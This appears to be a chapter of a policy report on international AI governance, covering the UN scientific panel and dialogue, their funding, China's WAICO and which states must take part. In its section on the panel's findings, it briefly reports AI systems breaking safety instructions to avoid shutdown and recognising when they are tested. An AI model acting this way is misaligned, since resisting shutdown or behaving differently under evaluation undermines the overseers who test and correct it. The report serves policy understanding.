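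## What do the United Nations panel and dialogue on AI provide?

The United Nations has tried to provide something steadier than the AI summits, whose subject changes with each host. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments. It had promised both a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement among UN members on digital cooperation. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, sets out the rules for both.

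The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year it must publish a report that reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and it can also publish shorter briefs. Its work must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can tell governments how well a safety measure works but not that they should adopt it. It cannot regulate or inspect anyone.

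The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. Neither the dialogue nor the panel may deal with military AI, so they can't address autonomous weapons.

### The vote on the panel

The 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, drew up the list. The resolution allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation, and candidates had to disclose any conflicts of interest. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany.

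The Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but the United States requested one on the appointments in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40 member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

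The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the organisation to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel can't regulate anything, so her argument works better against a body the UN might create later. The United States also could have objected sooner, on the day the Assembly created the panel. That day, the United States demanded a vote on a different resolution and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

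Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the member Russia had nominated, citing the nominee's ties to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour and urged the panel's members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

### What the panel reported

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its findings on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers subjects from health care and schools to cyberattacks. Its central concern is an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI but may get it too late to act.

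The members found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Models are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, so a good result may not predict how they behave in use. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and governments mainly see the results that companies choose to share.

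Other findings matter most to countries that buy AI from abroad. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening prevented blindness because an existing network of clinics treated the people it identified. Most governments, including many in rich countries, don't have the experts to assess a frontier model.

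The panel also cites a study which found that the length of the software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The next annual report is due in May 2027, ten months after the first. At that rate, the tasks would be about three to six times as long by then. The briefs should help the panel keep up, and in November 2026 it released one on building AI capacity.

The report makes no policy recommendations because the panel's co-chairs wanted to keep its work from becoming politicised, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute founded by co-chair Yoshua Bengio. The members sometimes come close to one, as when they write that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres "may help" poorer countries. That passage is a little awkward because the panel's secretariat is part of the UN, although the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. Jason Tucker,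 Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the report doesn't establish the panel's independence. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) list their article as a reading in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

### Is a second scientific report worth having?

The panel describes itself as the first global scientific body on AI, but two full editions of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, had already appeared. In a discussion held by Tanner and colleagues, some policy experts noticed how much the panel's report has in common with the International AI Safety Report. Both cover job disruption, biological risks, deepfakes and cyberattacks, and both find weaknesses in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system.

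A review of research is close to a best-shot good, because one thorough review can inform every government and a second review of the same studies adds little. The agreement between these two reviews is also less informative because Bengio is in charge of both. A sceptical minister would have more reason to change their mind if two unconnected teams had reached the same conclusions. But Bengio shares the chair of the UN panel with the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, and 38 other members had a say in the text.

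The better argument for the panel is that it reaches more governments. Its members include researchers from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis, and its co-chairs can discuss their work with the whole General Assembly up to twice a year. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue had never joined any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Officials from those countries may pay more attention to a report that their own government helped commission. The panel also spends more time on questions these officials are likely to face, such as whether a foreign model is safe in local languages.

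The panel has therefore probably added little to what scientists know about frontier AI, but shared that knowledge with more governments. It is too early to know whether those governments will do anything differently. If a regulator began testing models in its country's languages and cited the panel's work, that would be good evidence that the panel had made a difference.

### What the Geneva dialogue settled

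The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. By either count, some of the UN's 193 members did not attend. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

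Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who co-chaired the Dialogue with Egriselda López of El Salvador, said governments "must start transforming artificial intelligence into a global public good", IT-Online reports. He hoped Geneva would be AI's "San Francisco moment", referring to the city where countries signed the UN Charter in 1945. The more modest result was a summary in which the co-chairs observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out.

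| Area of convergence | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|
| AI could do a lot for development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity | Who decides whether a particular model is too risky? |
| Gaps in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them takes sustained investment | Who pays, and how much? |
| Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage | Which uses of AI should be illegal? |
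| Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work together | What may the UN decide? |

Governments didn't sign the co-chairs' four observations. None of the observations gives anyone a task or a deadline, so nobody will be able to check whether a country has complied.

The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions and showed disagreement about priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Governments have an obvious reason to prefer capacity-building, because a country that receives computers and training keeps most of the benefit, whereas it would share the benefit of safer frontier models with everyone.

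The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. The review is due during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when members may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion pointed out that the panel has a three-year term, but the Dialogue currently has a mandate to meet only once more.

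### Who pays

The General Assembly gave the two bodies no new money. In the resolution, it told the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose.

Some of this money goes through a UN fund that began in 2023. According to the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), donors had committed $8.6 million in total by March 2026. Besides AI, the money supports digital identity and payment systems, open-source software and a network of mayors. The fund published 2026 targets for those three programmes, ranging from $1.5 million to $4 million, but none for the panel or the Dialogue. The panel thanks its own donors in its report.

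| | Digital Cooperation Fund, by March 2026 | UN scientific panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, United Arab Emirates | Germany, Japan, Spain |
| Private donors | Co-Develop, Gates Foundation, Omidyar Network | Omidyar Network Fund |

The panel's report is a public good, available free even to the countries that voted against the panel. As with other public goods, states have a reason to let others pay for it, and most do. Only a few of the 117 states that voted for the appointments appear in the table. The secretariat writes that the panel could not have done its work without its four donors.

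Not every country that doesn't donate is a free rider. All UN members owe contributions to the regular budget, which pays for much of the UN's staff, so many have helped indirectly. The United States says it doesn't want the panel, so its position is similar to that of an oil exporter that opposes a climate treaty. Many poor countries have more urgent uses for the money.

The sums are also small. Divided equally among 193 members, $8.6 million comes to less than $45,000 each for more than two years of work. A few interested donors can therefore supply the good for everyone, as in Olson's privileged groups. The greater danger is that the panel will have too little money and depend too much on a handful of donors, rather than that it will disappear. A donor that disliked a finding could quietly stop giving. No AI company is on either list, but the resolution would allow one to contribute.

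Switzerland expects to spend nearly six million francs on one summit in 2027, almost as much as the fund had raised in total. The difference in funding makes sense if governments are partly paying for prestige, because hosting a summit attracts far more attention than paying for a secretariat. Spain offered to host the panel's first meeting in person.

The UN has a better remedy for free riding than most forums, since a member that falls two full years behind on its regular contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly. At the meeting that appointed the panel, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to bring their arrears below that limit. If members moved the panel's costs into the regular budget, all of them would have to contribute, including the United States, which voted against the panel and would probably resist the change.

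### The critics and the case for universal membership

Five coalitions of civil society groups assessed the Geneva meeting in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They welcomed it as a start, but thought women and Indigenous Peoples had too little say and governments seldom talked directly with other participants. They asked for help with visas and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. They also wanted the co-chairs to call for bans or moratoriums on uses such as mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and AI that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to build.

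Aneja and Gupta (2026) make a more basic criticism in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, which is that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms that delegates discussed, and the UN has no authority to turn the discussion into obligations. They also object that the Dialogue treated more access to AI as good in itself, and that neither the Dialogue nor the panel did enough to identify who was responsible for the harms. This last objection is a little unfair to the panel, which does blame part of the problem on companies that control the testing of their own models. Aneja and Gupta also describe the United States as absent, although it took part at a low level.

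Their most useful proposal is to separate questions that still need discussion from harms that are already well documented. For those harms, the Dialogue could give regulators practical tools, such as template rules for government purchases of AI or for reporting incidents. A country could use these without waiting for the United States or China to agree.

Guterres defends the UN's legitimacy to lead by arguing that it is the only body in which the whole world is represented. Aneja and Gupta partly agree. They credit the Dialogue with giving a hearing to countries that Western-led forums had often ignored, and more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa.

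Universal membership is most useful for work that needs many countries to take part, such as agreeing on a common format for incident reports. Governments may also be more willing to adopt a standard if they had a chance to object to it. Universal membership does much less to restrain a frontier developer, because governments of countries without such a developer can't slow a race by agreeing among themselves. The treaty review by Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues also supports smaller negotiations. Universal membership costs money too, since delegates from poor countries need funding to travel, and the Digital Cooperation Fund is raising enough to bring only a limited number of them.

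### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight, as Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026) reports. He wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that can't carry these out alone. The next day he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on common baselines for frontier systems and ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

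Three days before the summit, his own envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, had described a milder framework. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Countries would use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and many need the help. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, compared with six in low-income countries.

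A framework of this kind could improve the world's weakest defences, but it wouldn't stop an AI race. Guterres had said in September that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. The same is true of a voluntary framework, unless independent overseers can inspect the companies and someone acts on what they find.

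Mottley supported the call and went further, agreeing that a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency. She wants this to be a condition of sale. A company could do without Barbados as a customer, so the condition would work better if many countries demanded it together.

In a video message, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed putting more pressure on companies by making acceptance of the Paris Call for AI Security's principles a condition for access to markets. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Trade restrictions helped the Montreal Protocol in much the same way. For Macron's proposal to work, the principles would have to be precise enough for a government to tell when a company had broken them. Microsoft's president,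 Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but he also wanted it to spread more quickly, especially in the Global South.

The summit's organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. In a call to action, participants asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also proposed regional pools of AI chips and, Mottley said, urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the UN expected Chinese experts to attend.

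Guterres called for a framework with independent oversight within a year, by November 2027. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, and UN members had not yet chosen his successor when he made the call. The New York Dialogue will take place about halfway through that year. Resolution 79/325 requires its co-chairs to produce only common understandings on priorities, so governments would have to ask them for much more to get the framework by the deadline.

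## Whom does China's World AI Cooperation Organization benefit?

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has one main sponsor, China, whereas the UN's scientific panel depends on a handful of donors. China proposed WAICO, chose Shanghai as its headquarters and describes its own work on AI as providing international public goods. Most of what China has offered so far goes to particular countries, and little of it would lower the risk from AI. The offers may still be very valuable to those countries, and China has its own reasons to make them.

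### When one state pays for everyone

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country was stabilising the world economy. Before the First World War, Britain had kept its market open in bad times and lent money in a crisis. By 1929 Britain could no longer afford to do this, and the United States could have but didn't. Kindleberger concluded that a stable world economy needs one leading country to pay for goods that the rest won't supply. This leader resembles the large state in Olson's privileged group, which gains enough from a good to pay for it alone while the others free ride.

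In *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), the political scientist Duncan Snidal replied that many of these goods are excludable. A leader can close its market to a country that doesn't cooperate, or refuse to defend that country. Even when a good is public, a state strong enough to provide it alone may be strong enough to make others contribute. Snidal also thought a few middle-sized states could sometimes provide these goods together without a leader.

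In the earlier example of a privileged group, the large state put in 10 units and ended with 12, while the three small states ended with 14 each. Suppose the large state can exclude the others from the good. The good is worth 4 to each small state, so the large state can charge each one 3 for access. It then ends with 12 + 9 = 21, and the small states end with 11 each. All four still have more than the 10 they started with, but the large state has gained 11 and each small state only 1.

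Joseph Nye, another political scientist, applied Kindleberger's argument to China in his 2017 article *The Kindleberger Trap*. He worried that China might free ride on the international order, as the United States had in the 1930s, instead of contributing to it. On AI, the roles look almost reversed. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to UN panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. Yet the United States voted against the panel's members, while China founded an organisation. China seems to have avoided Nye's trap, but if Snidal is right, it matters whether the goods it supplies are really public.

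### What China means by an international public good

China became more cautious about calling AI a public good between 2023 and 2025. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, traces WAICO to the Global AI Governance Initiative that China proposed in 2023. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, the initiative's main principles include respect for national sovereignty and the development of AI as a global public good. In the translation of Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which China released in July 2025, AI "can also be an international public good". This is easier to defend than the claim that AI already is one, because it leaves open who would have to provide AI and on what terms.

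President Xi Jinping then used the term for the results of cooperation. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2025, he said he hoped WAICO would supply public goods by coordinating countries' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

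In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and how to keep AI available to all. In the Chinese text of the speech, he called China a committed provider of international public goods in AI. As evidence he listed a UN resolution on building AI capacity, a Chinese plan on the same subject, an initiative for international cooperation in applying AI, and WAICO. These are all texts or organisations, so they are at most tools for supplying a public good.

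Xi also announced that China will provide 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, build AI cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and help 30 countries use MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. Of these, the weather system comes closest to the economist's definition of a public good, although it doesn't protect people from AI risks. Once a government broadcasts a storm warning, everyone in the storm's path can use it, and nobody has a reason to keep others from hearing it.

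On AI risk, Xi's speech called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans. He also said that AI must always remain under human control, but none of the three new offers funds any of this.

### The conference and the founding agreement

Xi was speaking at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC, not to be confused with WAICO), an annual trade show and diplomatic meeting held in Shanghai since 2018. *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended, along with 1,568 experts. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reports that Xi had never attended in person before.

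Representatives of 29 states signed the agreement establishing WAICO on 16 July 2026, the day before the conference opened. They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and António Guterres attended the ceremony, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and SESEC's list of 37 also includes Tanzania, Dominica and Georgia. Of the 37 countries, 16 are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe.

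According to the international lawyer Magliveras (2026), who reviews the agreement article by article, WAICO has four purposes: to make human-centred AI available to all, to expand cooperation on fair terms, to narrow the gap in access to AI, and to address AI's risks together. It covers only civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, aligning rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. None of the functions he lists involves testing or restricting dangerous models. SESEC's summary of the working priorities doesn't mention either activity. It lists capacity-building, the matching service and support for the UN.

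A Council of all the members makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. At least two-thirds of the members must attend. They try to reach a consensus, and if they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With *n* members, the smallest number of votes that can carry a decision, if everyone present votes, is

$$\left\lceil \tfrac{2}{3} \left\lceil \tfrac{2}{3}\, n \right\rceil \right\rceil$$

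where the brackets mean rounding up.

| Members | Needed to hold a vote | Votes that can carry a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 |

Magliveras puts the number of votes needed at 13 for 29 members and one for three, though one vote would be enough only if one of the members present abstained. Either way, the rules he describes give China no veto. But a host has other kinds of influence, especially if it pays much of the budget and its experts run the courses.

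Members will owe annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has ten classes and a separate one for the least developed countries. The Council may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the money doesn't distort WAICO's purposes, and WAICO can earn income from joint projects. Compulsory dues address free riding better than the donations that support the UN panel. But the Council still has to agree on the scale, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

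The agreement takes effect after only three states ratify it, and Magliveras still treated this as a future step in late August 2026. He warns that WAICO could begin with very few members. The Montreal Protocol had a much stricter rule because its members were taking on costly duties and needed assurance that enough others would too. WAICO's members promise little beyond their dues, so they lose little if others are slow to ratify.

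### Testing the offers

| Offer | Kind of good | Likely effect on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training places | Private | Small, unless the courses teach safety |
| Open-weight models | Public once released | Can lower or raise it |
| Common technical standards | Public if published | Depends on the standard |
| A seat on the Council | Club | Indirect |
| Matching buyers with suppliers | Mostly private | Unclear |

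**Training.** A course place is rivalrous, because only one person can take it, and excludable, because the organisers choose who comes. If WAICO's 36 members other than China shared all 5,000 places equally, each could send about 28 people a year. The real number is probably lower, because the offer isn't limited to members. Still, 28 would be a big improvement for a ministry with three AI specialists, and people who return home can teach others.

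It is less clear how much WAICO adds. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) points out that before the agreement existed, China was already running workshops for developing countries and had opened AI cooperation centres with Laos and with the BRICS group of emerging economies. Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO mostly brings together activities that China already carries out with individual countries.

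Chinese open-weight models have probably done more for access to AI than any of the diplomatic offers, as participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion also suggested. Alibaba's open Qwen models have had nearly a billion downloads, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Just before the conference, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. But the companies didn't need WAICO to release these models, so the access they provide isn't a benefit of the organisation.

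Countries that get a model's weights for free still need hardware to run it. At half a byte per parameter, the weights of a model this size fill 1,400 gigabytes, so just loading them takes 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Countries without such hardware have to rent it, and the company renting it out can charge them or turn them away.

Open weights can also spread risk. CEIAS reports that, in some studies, leading Chinese models were easier to trick into giving dangerous answers than comparable Western ones. Blablová suggests that WAICO could help by promoting stricter safety tests. The Council can set up working groups, so it could create one to test the models its members use in the languages their citizens speak.

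China can't charge for weights that anyone can download, so the fee in Snidal's argument has to come from somewhere else. Vaknin (2026), in *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order*, expects it to come from switching costs. Suppose a health ministry has built its software around a Chinese model worth 10 a year to it, and a rival model worth 12 appears. If switching costs 5, the ministry needs two and a half years to recover the expense and may well stay with the Chinese model. The Chinese companies still may not profit much. The economist Alicia García Herrero argues in the CEIAS collection that open weights make it very hard to charge a high price, and that fierce competition at home is already squeezing these companies' margins.

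That makes it uncertain how long the supply will last. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models' weights. Models already released would remain public goods, but China could keep future ones for itself or for friendly countries. A country that plans its health service around future Chinese models could therefore be excluded from a good it relies on.

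Moonshot may also have been a free rider. Critics alleged that it trained Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of a model from the American company Anthropic. Moonshot denied this, and Vaknin notes that sceptics thought the two weeks between the models' launches left too little time for those outputs to have been central to the training.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonising technical standards and making AI systems work together among WAICO's functions. Agreeing on a standard is mainly a coordination problem, and WAICO could make it worse by creating a second standard where one already exists. If all 193 UN members used the same format for incident reports, all 18,528 pairs of countries could exchange reports directly. If WAICO's 37 members used one format and the other 156 used another, 5,772 of those pairs (37 × 156), nearly a third,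 would have to convert them. China would still gain if its companies already used the WAICO format.

WAICO offers a meeting place that any state can apply to join. The agreement sets no political conditions, but the Council has to approve each application. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares the proposed organisation with 14 other international bodies, laws and declarations on AI. It scores each one by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2 and the European Union's AI Act scored −2. China's own 2023 initiative was the only other entry at WAICO's end of the scale with membership open to every state.

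The score puts safety and human rights together on one side and development on the other, so it can't identify a body that cares about both development and catastrophic risk. Guey and colleagues also wrote before the signing and judged WAICO by its founders' intentions. The agreement and the list of members have since largely confirmed their three predictions: there is no values test, most members are developing countries, and few belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a mainly Western group. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are in both.

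### Can training raise the weakest link?

Who should be trained depends on the danger, so training people in countries with little expertise may not always be the best way to strengthen the weakest link.

If the danger is that a developer loses control of a very capable model, the weakest link is the least careful frontier developer. China is the only WAICO member with companies near the frontier. A course for officials from Zambia or Laos can't change how Alibaba or DeepSeek tests a model. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai received some of the lowest grades for safety frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. So China could probably reduce this risk more by requiring its developers to publish better frameworks and follow them than by training 5,000 people abroad. Europe has the same opportunity with the French company Mistral.

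Training people is more promising against misuse. Criminals can attack a hospital in any country with a model that somebody else built, and low-income countries have very few teams that can respond. More and better teams would protect those countries, and also their neighbours if the teams stopped an attack before it spread. Training could also help secure data centres, since a developer that stores its model in Malaysia needs people there who can guard the weights.

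Officials can also learn to test models before their governments buy them. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of AI safety institutes, so it could bring the network's testing methods to other African members. These benefits depend on what the courses teach. If they mainly explain how to build services on Chinese models, they will increase the use of those models but do little for safety. A new incident team staffed by former trainees would be good evidence that the courses had helped.

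### What supporters and critics say

The best argument for WAICO is that it addresses a neglected need. None of the eight Western or like-minded initiatives that Guey and colleagues examined put development at the centre of its agenda, while six of the seven others did, including WAICO. Bilal Habib Qazi, an analyst in Islamabad, argues in Asia Times (2026) that a body offering training fills a gap, and that countries used to receiving rules should accept an invitation to help write them. He also considers WAICO ordinary great-power diplomacy and wants to see whether the courses and centres materialise on the promised scale. Both points seem right, since a joint product need not come from a generous motive.

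Guterres gave the organisation some legitimacy by calling it a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he told the conference, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." All UN members already have a seat at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but they decide little there. In WAICO they would vote on a budget and a programme, but the organisation can't bind frontier developers.

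Critics worry most about influence. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, writes in the CEIAS collection that institutions shape officials' views of good practice by training them and setting standards. He expects WAICO to make state control of information seem normal. Basu similarly worries that a Chinese language model might censor material about the right to protest wherever people use it. Open weights partly address this concern because users can retrain a model to remove the censorship, but few ministries have the skills to find it.

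Iran, Myanmar and Belarus have all signed, which adds to the concern about human rights. But excluding countries for their values would be a mistake on some safety problems. A pathogen or a stolen model is just as dangerous in a dictatorship, and the nuclear treaties would have been useless if they had admitted only democracies. The human rights objection is much stronger for other work. A course on securing power grids is harmless enough, but one on facial recognition could help a government track its opponents.

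Another fear is that China will use WAICO to assemble votes at the United Nations. Basu thinks it will probably build agreement among members first and then coordinate their positions there. Guey and colleagues expect something similar and call it "a caucus with an address". But WAICO's 37 countries make up only 19% of the UN's members. An existing group on AI capacity-building, co-chaired by China and Zambia, has more than twice as many members, with 80 countries and UN bodies. Governments may be more willing to attend a seminar than to join an organisation. India has decided to stay out, according to Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained*, and Basu doubts that developing countries will adopt China's whole approach, since many of them also value human rights safeguards. Blocs are also common at the UN, and small countries often get more by bargaining together.

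Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, calls China's package of models, training and infrastructure a "tech trap", comparing it to the debts that some countries ran up under China's Belt and Road construction programme. The comparison fits a data centre that depends on Chinese maintenance better than a downloaded model, which its users can keep running without permission or payment. Governments can limit the risk by keeping their data in standard formats and periodically testing a second supplier's model.

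WAICO's supporters find vagueness the hardest criticism to answer. Some participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion called it "more of an optics exercise" because it came with no clear commitments. They also said, wrongly, that it had few African participants; ten of the 29 founders are African. The signed agreement, which includes voting rules, is a real advance on the 2025 outline. But the budget, leadership and first programme, which will determine who benefits, were still unsettled in August 2026.

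### The same question for Britain and the United States

Other countries also seek national benefits from AI governance. Five months before the Bletchley summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said he wanted Britain to become the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. That would have brought Britain jobs, prestige and influence over the rules. But the summit also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which outsiders could use.

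The United States is more open about its commercial interest. At the New Delhi summit, according to Basu, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the administration wanted "the world" to use American AI, from chips upwards. The American AI Action Plan treats diplomacy largely as a way to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

The closest US equivalent to WAICO is Pax Silica, a group the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, according to Tanner and colleagues, and its declaration isn't binding. The department plans to spend between $1 million and $50 million on each of three projects, starting with a system to speed up shipments through Panama's ports. Secure supply chains are mostly a club good, and excluding rivals is part of the purpose. Members can't be sure of their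 access either. Many asked for reassurance after the US government held up the release of an Anthropic model, and Blablová thinks such episodes make China look like the more predictable partner.

Kazakhstan has joined both the World AI Cooperation Organization and Pax Silica. Its president praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, three weeks after his country signed up to Pax Silica in Washington. A small state that can get courses from one power and chips from the other has some protection against the fee that Snidal described, because neither power can demand much while the other offers something similar.

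## Which states and companies have to take part?

China belongs to WAICO and the United States to Pax Silica, but neither group includes both of the leading AI powers. Either group could double its membership and still lack one of them. How much that matters depends on the task, since some safety work needs only two governments and their developers, while other work needs nearly every country.

### The case for a small group

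Very few organisations can build frontier AI. According to the UN panel's figures, the United States and China together have roughly 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, though these machines do other work besides training leading models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thinks international governance of frontier AI could focus on the 5 to 10 largest companies. He expected costs to keep the number small. He estimated that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4 and about five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people.

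Belfield also compares AI chips with nuclear equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports, controls goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

A small group of governments can discuss confidential details, notice quickly who has broken a promise, and agree on a text without having to satisfy countries that have no AI development to restrain. Barrett's treaty models also favour small groups, because in them a treaty with many members tends to last only if those members gain little from it.

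### The case for including everyone

People in countries without a frontier developer share the risk, so they can reasonably claim a say in how much risk developers take. They may also distrust rules that the leaders in AI write alone. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Pakistan was referring at least partly to American controls on chip exports.

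The suspicion has some basis. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Council for shared rules, and Roytburg points out that a few well-funded companies could most easily afford the testing and verification the two executives want. Clément Delangue, who runs the open-source AI company Hugging Face, told the Council that he worried less about powerful AI than about a few companies and countries controlling it.

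Advanced AI development may also spread to more countries. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. A country with one twenty-seventh of the leaders' computing power could then match today's best models in three years (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). A model that can help someone make a biological weapon would still be dangerous then, even though the leaders would have better ones. An agreement between two countries might therefore work for a few years and then need more members.

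Both arguments are right about different tasks.

| Task | Who has to take part |
|---|---|
| Slowing or pausing frontier development | The United States, China and their leading developers |
| Tracking AI chips | Those two countries, the places that make chips and chipmaking machines, and countries with large data centres |
| Protecting model weights | Every company and government that holds a copy |
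| Warning about incidents | Every country that an incident could reach |
| Using a common format for reports | As many countries as possible, though a few can start |

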